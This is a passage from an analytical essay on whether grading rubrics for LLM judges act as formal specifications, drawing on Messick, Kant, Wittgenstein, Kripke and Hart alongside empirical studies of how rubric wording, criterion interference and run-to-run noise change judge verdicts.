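What went wrong with the aspirin reply is known in educational testing as "construct underrepresentation". Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, defined this as an assessment being too narrow and omitting important parts of the construct, the quality it is supposed to measure. The opposite fault is "construct-irrelevant variance", where scores differ for reasons unrelated to the construct. For example, a maths test full of difficult prose will underrate students who are good at maths but read poorly. Messick thought that both faults affect every assessment, and that people often disagree about which differences are irrelevant. The haemophilia rubric, for instance, takes away 10 points if the instruction to call for help comes in the third sentence instead of the second, which could be a quibble about layout or, in an emergency, a fair penalty.

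Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, apply the idea to rubrics for creative writing. Much like Sadler, they object that a finite list of dimensions must underrepresent literary quality, and that a weighted sum ignores how the dimensions of a story affect each other. They also report that their own attempt to divide creative quality into a tree of separate items failed.

Their argument about finite lists is weaker than it seems because, even if every rubric leaves something out, some leave out much less than others. Messick treated the extent of the problem as something to investigate for each use of a test. The complaint about weighted sums is fair but applies only to one kind of formula. A cap, such as a rule that no story with an incoherent plot may score above 3, is also a formula, and it makes the value of one quality depend on another.

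A rubric can also underrepresent what it is meant to measure and still be a formal specification, as BLEU is even though it leaves out meaning. Messick's concept instead gives reason to doubt that a formal specification of good medical advice, or good fiction, would be a good one. For Messick, validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. The aspirin reply's perfect score is correct as arithmetic, but it is a mistake to take it to mean that the advice is safe.

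### When one criterion affects another

A rubric can also fail to be a specification in a way that has nothing to do with missing criteria. If the criteria are really independent units, as Chen and colleagues' definition requires, the verdict on one should not depend on which others the judge is considering. In symbols, if two rubrics R and R′ both contain the criterion r, a judge M grading a conversation c should satisfy

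M(c, R)[r] = M(c, R′)[r]

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* tested this with three Qwen3 models and a small Llama model. Each judge graded the same answers twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with all the criteria in a single prompt. The team also varied the size of the rubric, shuffled the order of the criteria, and added criteria from unrelated conversations.

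On HealthBench, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict both ways for 89% of the criteria, but every verdict stayed the same in only 36% of the conversations. The second figure mostly follows from the first. If each of ten verdicts has an 89% chance of staying the same, and they change independently, all ten stay the same about 30% of the time. Even so, changing 11% of verdicts is a serious problem. In the haemophilia case, a changed verdict on either 10-point criterion would move the score by 0.4. Random variation can't account for the 11%, since the models gave the same verdict at least 98% of the time when the team repeated the same evaluation.

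Scores on graded scales were less consistent than yes-or-no verdicts. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B gave a criterion the same score alone and alongside others only 72% of the time. The average difference grew from 0.20 points with two criteria in the prompt to 0.36 with eight. When the team added irrelevant criteria, only 20% of the answers kept all their original scores. Qwen3-14B gave a one-line answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for factual support when that was the only criterion, but 2 when it also graded comprehension and readability. In the same comparison, the comprehension score rose from 3 to 4.

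Unit tests can have a similar fault, passing or failing depending on the order in which they run. Programmers treat this as a bug to fix, and a defender of rubrics as specifications can say the same here. The obvious fix is to judge each criterion separately, as the HealthBench protocol already does, but with an average of 11.5 criteria per conversation in the study's sample, that takes many more calls. The team also trained the judges to make their joint verdicts match their separate ones. This raised agreement for Qwen3-8B on ResearchQA from 77% to 91%, but did not raise it for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench. These are small models by current standards, and criteria judged together may interfere with each other less in stronger judges. But on ResearchQA, the 32B model was less consistent than the 8B one before training.

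It is less clear that the separate verdicts are the right ones. The study uses them as its standard but acknowledges that related criteria may provide useful context. On HealthBench, Qwen3-8B's joint verdicts agreed with those of GPT-4.1, a stronger model, 77% of the time, compared with 73% for its separate verdicts. For Qwen3-32B, the separate verdicts agreed slightly more often, 83% against 82%. A careful marker who has just found a factual error may read the next paragraph more sceptically, sometimes rightly. Separate calls prevent this useful influence as well as the harmful kind. They also can't make the criteria independent of each other. Two of the four criteria for the haemophilia reply are about the same missing phone call.

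### Predictions

If rubrics are formal specifications, anyone should be able to calculate beforehand how much a change to a rubric's content will change scores. Removing the two criteria about calling for help should raise the haemophilia reply's score from −0.12 to 7/15, or 0.47. The judge may have learned that leaving out this advice is dangerous, but that should not affect the score once the rubric no longer mentions it.

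On this view, paraphrasing a rubric should not change a judge's results. PReMISE's audit found average correlations of only 0.37 to 0.70 between results under different paraphrases of the same criteria, depending on the source of the rubric. This is a problem for the view, but it gives little support to the rival view that judges rely on their own learned standards, since such judges should not be sensitive to paraphrase either.

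The two views differ most over criteria that the judge has reason to think are wrong. Suppose a rubric awards 10 points to replies that do not tell the clinician to call for help. A judge that carries out specifications would award the points, while one that grades by learned judgment would tend to withhold them or adjust another criterion's score to compensate, as Sadler's teachers did when the total came out wrong. If a rubric gives two answers the same score, a judge that only applies the rubric should declare a tie.

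## The view that every criterion needs judgment to apply it

The third view holds that applying a written criterion always takes judgment, so the first two views are wrong to treat written criteria and learned judgment as competing ways to decide the verdict. A person or a model has to recognise whether a particular answer meets a criterion, and writing more criteria doesn't remove that step. The wording still matters, since it limits which verdicts anyone can defend.

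Suppose a medical rubric awards 5 points if a reply "advises seeing a doctor when appropriate". A 60-year-old man writes that he has had crushing chest pain for half an hour, and the chatbot suggests an antacid. The reply clearly fails the criterion. A 30-year-old woman writes that she has had a mild headache for three days, since she got new glasses that blur slightly at the edges. The chatbot suggests a painkiller and a visit to the optician, and doesn't mention a doctor. It is much harder to say whether this reply fails the same criterion.

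### Kant's regress

Kant gave the classic argument in *The Analytic of Principles*, part of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). He distinguished understanding, which supplies rules, from judgment, which determines whether a particular case falls under a rule. He argued that logic can't provide general instructions for judgment, because those instructions would be more rules, and applying them would also take judgment.

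The headache case shows how this happens:

1. The judge has to decide whether seeing a doctor is appropriate. The developer adds a definition: it is appropriate when the symptoms could indicate a serious condition.
2. Almost any headache could indicate a serious condition, so the judge has to decide how likely is likely enough. The developer adds a list of warning signs: sudden onset, fever, a stiff neck or changed vision.
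3. The woman's new glasses blur at the edges, so the judge has to decide whether that is changed vision. The developer could add a rule about glasses, and the judge would then have to apply that.

Definitions are useful despite the regress, because each one removes some doubt. But however many the developer writes, the judge still has to recognise whether the case falls under the last one.

Kant concluded that judgment is a talent that people can practise but nobody can teach. A physician may know the rules of medicine well enough to teach them and still misapply them, for lack of talent or practice with examples. He called examples the "go-cart of judgment", after the frame that held up a child learning to walk. He also thought that examples seldom fit a rule exactly, and that people who rely on them start to use rules as formulas instead of principles. Developers who put sample verdicts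 in a judge prompt take a similar risk, because a judge given three examples about chest pain might check for chest pain instead of applying the criterion.

### Wittgenstein's pupil

Wittgenstein (1953), in *Philosophical Investigations*, argued that the same regress arises even in arithmetic, where applying a criterion might seem to take no talent. In his example, a teacher trains a pupil to write number series on orders such as "+2" and tests the pupil up to 1000. When asked to continue the "+2" series beyond 1000, the pupil writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher objects, and the pupil replies that this is going on in the same way. The pupil has understood the order as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". Everything the pupil wrote during training fits this reading as well as the usual one, so repeating the old examples won't help.

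The teacher could say that 1002 was the number they meant. But they probably didn't think of that step when they gave the order, and certainly not of the infinitely many others. They could rephrase the order as "write the next number but one", but the pupil could misread this too. For any action, someone with enough ingenuity can find one interpretation under which it obeys the rule and another under which it breaks the rule. It would then make no sense to speak of obeying or breaking rules.

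Wittgenstein called this paradox a misunderstanding. It arises from assuming that people must interpret a rule every time they follow it, replacing one expression of the rule with another. He argued that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation, and that people show it in what they do and in what they treat as a mistake. Training can explain how someone came to react to a signpost, but following a signpost also requires an established custom of using signposts. Teachers pass on such customs through examples and practice, approving some attempts and rejecting others. Eventually people run out of reasons for what they do and act as they have learned to. This works because they largely agree, as when mathematicians, he noted, don't come to blows over whether someone has obeyed a rule.

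Rewriting a rubric is interpretation in this sense. When PReMISE replaces an abstract word with a description of something a judge can observe, it substitutes one expression of the criterion for another. This helps only if judges already apply the new wording more consistently than the old.

Wittgenstein's answer also limits what "judgment" can mean in the third view. Someone who writes 1002 after 1000 usually has no doubts and isn't choosing between readings. "Judgment" therefore means an ability that every verdict relies on and the text doesn't supply, not deliberation over every verdict. Discretion, a real choice between verdicts, is much less common.

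### Kripke and the missing fact

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke turned the paradox into a challenge, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out in detail. Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, they answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant a different function, "quus":

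x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise

Then the answer should have been 5. All their past sums fit quus as well as plus. The sceptic grants them a perfect memory and asks what fact about them shows that they meant plus.

They might cite a general instruction that they learned, but the sceptic can reinterpret its words too. They could more plausibly cite their disposition to answer 125. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives Kripke's two replies. First, some numbers are too large for anyone to add, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from addition only for those numbers. Second, a disposition describes what someone would answer, whereas meaning plus is supposed to determine what they should answer. For example, a person who habitually forgets to carry a digit is disposed to get sums wrong.

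The second reply applies directly to judge models, because learned judgment is a disposition to grade. Knowing that a judge would pass the headache reply doesn't settle whether it should. A record of agreeing with physicians on every test conversation doesn't settle this either. If none of the patients in those conversations was over 90, the judge may be using "appropriate" as the physicians do, or in a way that differs for the very old.

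Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply Kripke's argument to language models, treating the training data as the finite history of use. In their tests, models added almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy collapsed on longer numbers. A better model might not fail this way, but Kripke's sceptic would still question which rule it was following, even if it had never made a mistake.

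Kripke's solution, which he attributed to Wittgenstein, accepts that there is no such fact. People may still say that Jones means plus if Jones's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. This requires a community, because nobody could disagree with a Robinson Crusoe who had been alone since birth, so whatever seemed right to him would be right.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that other philosophers rejected both the reading and the solution. Baker and Hacker argued that Wittgenstein wanted to expose the paradox as a confusion, and that acting regularly over time is enough for a practice, even for Crusoe. Blackburn objected that a community is no better off than an individual, because its dispositions are also finite and whatever seems right to it would be right. Crusoe could also compare his present use of a sign with his past use. These philosophers agree that following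 a rule depends on practice, but disagree about whether a practice needs other people.

### "No vehicles in the park"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart discusses a less drastic version of the problem in *The Concept of Law* (1961), using a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Heydari and Leowald (2026) summarise the argument in *Closing the Loop*, a proposal for formally verified legal AI. The rule has a "core of settled meaning" that clearly includes cars, and a "penumbra of doubt" that includes toy cars, bicycles and a tank on a war memorial. Judges have to use discretion in the penumbra.

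Hart called this feature of general language "open texture". *Metis AI* (Li, 2026) connects it with Wittgenstein's point that a community's practice, rather than a rule's text, determines how the rule applies to a new case. Even in the clear case of cars, people have to apply the park sign, but they all apply it in the same way. Better drafting can change which cases fall in the penumbra, but can't eliminate it. A council that banned "motor vehicles" would let in ordinary bicycles, but would then have to decide about electric ones.

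Lawyers also distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, mostly settles in advance what is allowed, while a standard, such as "drive reasonably", leaves more of that decision to whoever applies the law. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (Nay, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Louis Kaplow, who wrote in 1992 that rules typically cost more to create, while standards tend to cost more to interpret and apply. Rubrics involve the same trade-off. HealthBench's physicians did much of the work in advance by writing criteria for each conversation. "Advises seeing a doctor when appropriate" takes a minute to write and could serve for all 5,000 conversations, but the judge would have to decide in each one whether seeing a doctor is appropriate.

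Even rules leave some decisions to the people who apply them. Nay cites an experiment in which 52 programmers independently wrote code to enforce simple speed limits. The programs issued significantly different numbers and types of tickets when run on the same driving data. A programmer has to decide, for instance, whether ten minutes above the limit is one offence or several.

Nay argues that the costs are reversed for AI, because training a model to understand a standard is expensive but the model can then apply it cheaply to cases that nobody listed. Nay also argues that the model doesn't need a court to resolve what the standard means, because it has learned from past decisions. The claim about cost is plausible, and it helps explain why rubrics that contain words like "appropriate" can work. The claim about courts doesn't account for the penumbra. A model can learn from past decisions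 how physicians have treated similar cases, but it can't use those decisions to settle a case where they conflict.

### Which verdicts the text allows

In the chest pain case, the only defensible verdict is to fail the antacid reply, because anyone who passed it would have to claim that half an hour of crushing chest pain is no reason to see a doctor.

In the headache example, one judge could fail the reply because three days of headache with some blurring calls for at least "see a doctor if this doesn't improve". Another could pass it because the glasses explain the symptoms, and unnecessary referrals worry patients and waste appointments. Both are reasonable readings of "when appropriate", but a judge that failed the reply for being curt would be misapplying the criterion.

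The text of a criterion therefore limits which verdicts are defensible, and the judge chooses if more than one remains. If learned judgment had replaced the criteria, the judge could fail the curt reply for its tone alone. If rubrics were formal specifications, the headache case would be a bug that a developer could fix by requiring replies to state which symptoms should prompt a visit. Adding that requirement would often be worthwhile, but it would have doubtful cases of its own, such as a reply that only says to "keep an eye on it".

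On the third view, a rubric's text can still determine which criteria apply and how their scores are combined. If Wittgenstein is right, adding up the points also depends on a practice, but people agree so completely about sums that no discretion is left. No standard applies itself on this view, but a specification can still be formal in the sense that everyone applies it the same way.

The view may therefore seem trivial, since even adding two numbers takes judgment in this sense. Its substantial claim is that criteria for open-ended work will keep producing cases like the headache, however carefully people write the criteria.

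### Whether a judge model belongs to a practice

If shared practice and correction stop the regress, it matters whether a judge model takes part in any practice. The model has learned from an enormous record of how people use words, but learning from a record doesn't involve being corrected by other people. Fenoglio (2026) argues in *Asymmetric Communication* that matching a pattern is not following a rule. A machine can produce correct sums without following the rule of addition, because following it means belonging to a practice in which others can challenge one's answers and demand reasons. On this view, when people use language models, only the people determine what counts as correct, and only they are accountable. A more capable model wouldn't change this, because the requirement concerns the model's position in the practice, not its behaviour. Barman and colleagues similarly argue that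 other people continually hold a speaker to a rule, while a model in a test is checked only against an unchanging record of judgments about fixed cases.

If Fenoglio is right, a judge model's "criterion met" doesn't count as a verdict until a person accepts it. The output may still be reliable. A pocket calculator doesn't follow the rule of addition in this sense either, and people trust it because they can check its sums. But the headache verdict has no independent answer to check it against, so if nobody reviews it, nothing distinguishes a defensible choice from whatever the judge happened to output.

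One reply is that developers have already corrected models by training them on people's choices between answers. This resembles Wittgenstein's description of teaching by approval and rejection. But Wittgenstein also held that training explains only what causes a reaction. This kind of correction also stops when training ends, and a choice between two answers gives little guidance on how to read "when appropriate".

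Physicians could keep correcting the judge by auditing a sample of its verdicts and rewriting its prompt when they find a misreading. But if 500 of 10,000 verdicts are doubtful, a random sample of 200 will include only about ten of them, and the physicians may disagree about those ten. The judge also has to interpret the rewritten prompt, and nobody corrects its interpretation until the next audit. Fenoglio could accept all of this, since people would be doing all the correcting.

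A right of appeal comes closer to legal practice. Heydari and Leowald use the philosopher John Horty's work to describe how precedents could narrow the penumbra. Suppose a court bans a moped from the park because the danger its speed poses to pedestrians outweighs its recreational use. A later court must then ban a motorised scooter that poses the same danger, but must allow a child's tricycle, because there is no reason to ban it. An ambulance raises a consideration that no court has weighed, so the court may decide either way, and its decision guides later ones. A medical panel could similarly rule that replies about headaches must say when to see a doctor, because a missed illness could do far more harm than unneeded advice. Developers could then add the ruling to the judge prompt.

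But someone still has to recognise whether a new case raises the same consideration as an old one, which is Kant's problem again. Appeals also need someone to bring them. A student may contest an unfair grade, but when a judge model grades thousands of another model's test answers, probably nobody will contest an individual verdict.

The strength of the objection depends partly on what a practice requires. If regular use over time is enough, as Baker and Hacker argued, a judge model that applies a criterion consistently might count as having a practice. If a practice requires a community, audits and appeals subject the model to a community's scrutiny, but they don't make it a member that can hold others to account. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems such a position. Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't support either of the other views, because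 it concerns who can apply a criterion, not whether applying one takes judgment. It is a good reason to have people take responsibility for doubtful verdicts.

### Clear cases and doubtful cases

If the third view is correct, competent judges with the same rubric should agree in clear cases and diverge in doubtful ones. Two judge models should both give the antacid reply a failing verdict but might disagree about the headache reply, even if each model gives the same verdict every time. This pattern fits the finding that judges agree more about whether an answer refused a request than about cultural sensitivity. Rewording the criterion should rarely change the verdict in the chest pain case but could change it in the headache case. More capable judges should disagree less where missing knowledge caused the disagreement, but not necessarily where physicians also disagree.

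For a fair test, physicians could grade the replies independently beforehand, and the researchers could count a case as clear if nearly all the physicians agreed. If the researchers instead defined doubtful cases as those on which the judge models disagree, the prediction would be true by definition. Judge models might still agree on doubtful cases because they learned the same tendencies from similar training data, so their agreement wouldn't prove that a case was clear. If judge models with the relevant medical knowledge often disagreed over replies like the antacid one, that would be strong evidence against the view.

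## How far the wording of the criteria controls the verdict

Rewording a judge's instructions while leaving the answers unchanged can test the three views. If the first is right, few verdicts should change. If the second is right, verdicts should change only when the rewording changes the meaning. If the third is right, most of the changed verdicts should be in doubtful cases.

### Four levels of instruction

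In an early test at Microsoft, Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues (2025, *Evaluating the Evaluator*) had language models score texts from eight datasets with four levels of instruction. People had already scored these texts on a total of 34 criteria, from fluency to logical correctness. The first level used no prompt and took the model's perplexity on the text as the score. The second asked for a quality score from 1 to 5. The third also named a criterion, such as "Logicality", and the fourth added a definition and a description of each score. For logicality, a story full of absurdities would get 1 and a story that agreed completely with common sense would get 5.

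Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model. If the model gives the words of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, each based on the words before it, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model assigned every word in a text a probability of 1/4, the text's perplexity would be 4. Instructions don't affect perplexity, so comparing it with human ratings shows how well the model's training alone matches those ratings.

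The table gives average correlations with the human scores.

| Judge | Perplexity | Quality only | Criterion named | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | – | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Phi-3 Medium | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Murugadoss and colleagues found an overall gain of no more than 4% from more detailed rubrics, although some of the smaller models gained more. GPT-4 Turbo gained almost nothing when the prompt defined a criterion as well as naming it. On criteria about writing quality, perplexity correlated at 0.51 with human scores, compared with 0.44 for prompting. These results are consistent with the view that the judge has already learned what "logical" means, and that naming the criterion is enough to make it apply that meaning.

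But the averages hide some large effects. For harmlessness, the correlation rose from 0.49 with the generic prompt to 0.75 when the prompt named the criterion and 0.93 with the full rubric. For insightfulness, the full rubric lowered it from 0.44 to 0.34. Full rubrics also helped with creative stories, whose criteria included less familiar ones such as surprise.

Correlation is also a poor measure of how many scores the wording changed. If a detailed rubric made a judge take one point off every score, the correlation with human scores would stay the same. These rubrics mostly spelled out what people ordinarily mean by a word, so a judge's scores could correlate well with human scores whether it followed the rubric or its own learned standard. Murugadoss and colleagues did not test instructions that contradict the judge's standard, leaving that to future work.

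### Whether criterion scores explain the verdict

A rubric might also affect the criterion scores without determining the overall verdict. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Judgment Becomes Noise* by measuring what they call schematic adherence, the share of variance in a judge's overall verdicts that its own criterion scores explain. They used Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult prompts from real users. The judge used a five-point scale to compare each model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict on the same scale.

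A regression finds the weights that best reproduce the overall verdicts:

oᵢ = β₀ + β₁fᵢ₁ + β₂fᵢ₂ + … + β₅fᵢ₅ + εᵢ

Here oᵢ is the overall score in comparison i, the f values are the five criterion scores, the β values are weights that stay the same for every comparison, and εᵢ is whatever the weights fail to explain. The quality of the fit is

R² = 1 − Σ(oᵢ − ôᵢ)² / Σ(oᵢ − ō)²

where ôᵢ is the score that the weights predict and ō is the average score. R² is 1 if the weights reproduce every verdict and 0 if they do no better than guessing the average each time. The team also fitted a version with squares and products of the criterion scores, and used the higher R² of the two.

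| Judge | Variance left unexplained |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0% to 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4% to 90.5% |

The scores for most pairs of criteria were also correlated above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges don't follow their rubrics and can barely tell the criteria apart.

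The first conclusion doesn't follow directly, because the judges were prompted to consider how much each criterion should count for the task and subject. A judge that did so would use different weights for different questions, but the regression fits only one set. Suppose a judge scores two answers on correctness and style, giving +1 or −1 depending on which answer is better. On coding questions it follows correctness alone, and on requests for poems it follows style alone. If half the questions are of each kind and the two scores are unrelated, the best fixed weights are ½ and ½. They predict the verdict exactly when the scores agree and predict 0 when they differ, so R² is 0.5 even though the judge followed the prompt every time. Adding squares and products of the scores to the regression doesn't raise R² in this case.

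This defence is weaker if the criterion scores are closely correlated, because the choice of weights then makes little difference. In the example, R² is (1 + r)/2, where r is the correlation between the two scores. At r = 0.93, only 3.5% of the variance would be unexplained. If the high correlations also hold for individual comparisons, changing weights could account for only a small part of the gap, even for GPT-4o-mini.

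Noise also lowers R². DeepSeek-R1-32B often failed to give scores in a form the software could read, with failure rates from 8% to 40% depending on the setting, and the software then recorded no preference. GPT-4o-mini failed 0.06% of the time. Verdicts can also vary between identical runs, and no set of weights can predict random variation. Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measured this variation separately in a follow-up, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, by running each judge five times, though they still treat low schematic adherence as a bias to limit. The DeepSeek figure probably reflects the judge's unreliability at least as much as any standard of its own.

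High adherence wouldn't show that the rubric controls the verdict either. A judge could form a general impression of which answer is better and give that same score on all five criteria. Its R² would be 1 even though it had ignored the rubric. Correlations above 0.93 look rather like this, although the prompt may have contributed, since it included the claim that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. The judges also scored all the criteria in one pass, which can let one score influence another, as *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* found. Schematic adherence measures whether a judge's scores fit together, so testing whether the rubric's text controls them requires changing the text.

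### Rewording compared with an unchanged rerun

If a judge changes some of its verdicts every time it runs, a study that rewords the prompt will find some changes that the wording didn't cause. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, October 2026) separated these from the changes that the wording did cause. The study used 500 prompts from a later version of Arena-Hard, each with one answer from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. The judge, GPT-4.1, compared every pair in both orders to offset position bias, and the two verdicts were averaged into a win for one model or a tie.

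Yorke wrote eight sets of instructions by combining three choices:

- The criteria were either Arena-Hard's own, which include helpfulness, relevance and concision, or a set that put accuracy first.
- The judge either reasoned before its verdict or returned only the verdict.
- The prompt either left out any description of the task or described it as coding assistance.

The default setup used Arena-Hard's criteria, with reasoning and no description. Yorke ran each setup at least twice on the same day, with the same version of GPT-4.1 and at temperature zero, which is supposed to minimise randomness. Repeating the default setup changed the outcome for 21.2% of the prompts, but these changes mostly cancelled out, so the overall score moved by about one point out of 100.

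Yorke measured the effect of new instructions by taking the share of outcomes that differed between two setups and subtracting the average share that changed when each setup was rerun.

| Change from the default setup | Outcomes that differed | Average change on reruns | Excess, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | 23.3% | 19.5% | 3.8 |
| Accuracy-first criteria | 26.9% | 20.2% | 6.7 |
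| Verdict without reasoning | 41.6% | 13.4% | 28.2 |

More than a quarter of the outcomes changed under the accuracy-first criteria, but judging by the reruns, three quarters of those changes were noise. Noise may also explain part of PReMISE's low correlations between paraphrases, since its judge also varied when it repeated a comparison.

The setups differ in too many ways to show that criteria matter little and reasoning matters a lot. Arena-Hard's default prompt has the judge write its own answer first, compare both answers with it and correct any mistakes. The accuracy-first prompt changes the criteria, but it also drops these steps and adds safety as a constraint. The prompt for a verdict without reasoning drops the steps too, along with a sentence about when an answer should ask for clarification. Yorke therefore attributes the effects to each set of instructions as a whole.

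The judge also rarely reversed the winner, despite the 28.2 points. Without reasoning, it did so on only 4.0% of prompts, while ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. With the accuracy-first criteria, it reversed the winner on 5.1%, compared with 2.0% when the default setup was repeated. That difference may understate the effect criteria can have, because Arena-Hard's criteria already include correctness and the prompts were about coding and mathematics, where a judge would probably put accuracy first anyway.

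In a separate experiment in May, Yorke kept the default instructions and replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The share of outcomes that changed was 19.0 points higher than in a rerun of the default setup. But Yorke ran Gemini only once, with different software and settings and with its internal reasoning switched off, and subtracted only the rate at which outcomes changed when GPT-4.1 was rerun. Comparing this figure with the 6.7 points therefore doesn't show that the judge matters three times as much as the criteria.

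One prompt shows how easily a single comparison can mislead. The prompt was a programming problem with three worked examples, so Yorke could run both answers against them. GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three and o3-mini's passed them all, yet in May the default judge gave GPT-4.1 mini a decisive win. The accuracy-first judge preferred the working program. The default judge did too when Yorke ran it again in August, so this prompt is weak evidence that explicit criteria change the verdict.

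The unstable outcomes were concentrated among close calls. A rerun changed the outcome 43.4% of the time when a separate run of the default setup had produced a tie, and about 5% of the time when that run had shown a strong preference. This is roughly what the third view predicts, but Yorke deliberately chose two models of similar strength. The margin also comes from the judge itself, so it doesn't show whether people would find those prompts close too.

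### Detailed prompts and stricter judges

*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) tested ten reasoning models, most of them newer than the judges in the earlier studies. In one task, the judges received 600 difficult questions, each with an answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro and the verified correct answer, and decided whether Gemini's answer was right. The prompts ranged in length from a basic instruction alone to a version that added detailed rules, a step-by-step procedure and examples.

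The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the amount of detail in the prompt changed a judge's accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. But it changed which mistakes they made. Wrongly accepted answers made up 81.3% of the errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. For a judge that makes 21 errors in 600 verdicts, wrongly accepted answers would fall from about 17 to 11, and wrongly rejected ones would rise from about 4 to 10. Nine of the ten models became stricter with more detail.

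Changing the model altered 4.1% of verdicts, compared with 2.5% for changing the amount of detail. On the 47 answers that divided the judges most, the figures were 36.5% and 17.5%. Some of these changes are probably noise, since switching between low and medium reasoning effort altered 2.0% of verdicts without making the judges systematically more or less accurate or lenient. There was no unchanged rerun to measure the noise directly.

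The task also left little room for wording to affect accuracy, because the judges could compare each answer with the correct one. When at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on an item, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority verdict as the truth, which may make the judges look more accurate than an independent check would. More detailed prompts brought the judges closer to human raters on a more subjective task, rating how toxic a sentence is, but made almost no difference when the judges rated sentiment.

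### Rewording that keeps the same criterion

The longer prompts in that study contained new information. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) came closer to changing only the wording. Six models answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a safety benchmark, and one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified each answer as harmful or not under 12 different prompts. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. They differed in whether the judge assessed the answer claim by claim or as a whole, and whether the prompt described the judge as an expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each combination.

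The judge called between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's answers harmful, depending on the version of the prompt. Most of that range appeared among three expert prompts that were supposed to be equivalent. All three asked for claim-by-claim assessment, but the shares were 13.3%, 15.3% and 33.3%.

Zhang didn't rerun the prompts unchanged, but noise probably doesn't explain a 20-point difference. Random changes mostly cancel out in a percentage based on 400 answers, as they did in Yorke's overall scores. The third version was also stricter than the other two in every combination for five of the six models. Zhang points to phrases such as "seasoned content safety specialist", which replaced "senior AI safety evaluator" in the expert prompts. These phrases can't be the whole explanation, because the third version was also stricter in prompts that didn't describe the judge as an expert.

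Copyright requests accounted for most of the variation in verdicts. They make up a quarter of the benchmark, and the share of answers to them that the judge labeled harmful varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts. No other category varied by more than 5.4 points. The definition of harm fits a request for a bomb recipe much better than a request for song lyrics, and it leaves unclear whether a close paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful. The judge had to decide without that guidance, and incidental wording in the prompt influenced its verdicts. The study has no human labels, so it can't show which prompt produced the right verdicts.

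*When Rubrics Backfire*, a paper from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, calls rubrics a "sensitive control interface rather than a neutral specification". Developers often edit a rubric and then check the judge on a benchmark. The paper describes natural-looking edits that keep the criteria and leave benchmark performance intact but lower the judge's accuracy in another domain, by 27.9% in the worst case. A developer can therefore test a new wording, see no harm on the benchmark and miss a loss of accuracy elsewhere.

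### Reversing the criterion

Unlike the experiments above, the one in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling* (Jia, Song and colleagues, 2025) set the criteria firmly against the judge's own preferences. The researchers collected 10,794 pairs of answers to creative and everyday requests. Users of a public website had already voted on each pair. For each pair, GPT-4o wrote one set of criteria that would favour the first answer and another that would favour the second. If the first answer was long and detailed, for example, one set might ask for depth and the other for brevity. A judge then assessed the same pair under each set.

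GPT-4.1's choice matched the criteria 95.7% of the time when they favoured the answer the user had preferred, and 89.3% when they favoured the other answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 95.1% and 83.3%. Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, picked the user-rejected answer 40.5% of the time without criteria and 78.6% of the time when the criteria favoured it.

Reversing the criteria reversed most of the verdicts, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that criteria merely prompt a judge to apply preferences it has already learned. GPT-4.1's six-point gap suggests that a learned preference still has some influence, and Jia and colleagues attribute this to models learning popular preferences in training. When they trained a version of Qwen3-4B to follow stated criteria, the gap disappeared, with scores of 97.0% and 97.5%.

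The test made the criteria easy to follow, though. GPT-4o was given both answers when it wrote the criteria, so they described real differences between the answers. Two people checked 50 of the pairs and found both answers acceptable in over 92% of cases, so following the criteria seldom meant choosing a bad answer. When the team replaced a minority of the criteria with ones that favoured the other answer, GPT-4.1 chose the answer that most of the criteria favoured only 72.1% of the time. It did much better when all the criteria favoured the same answer.

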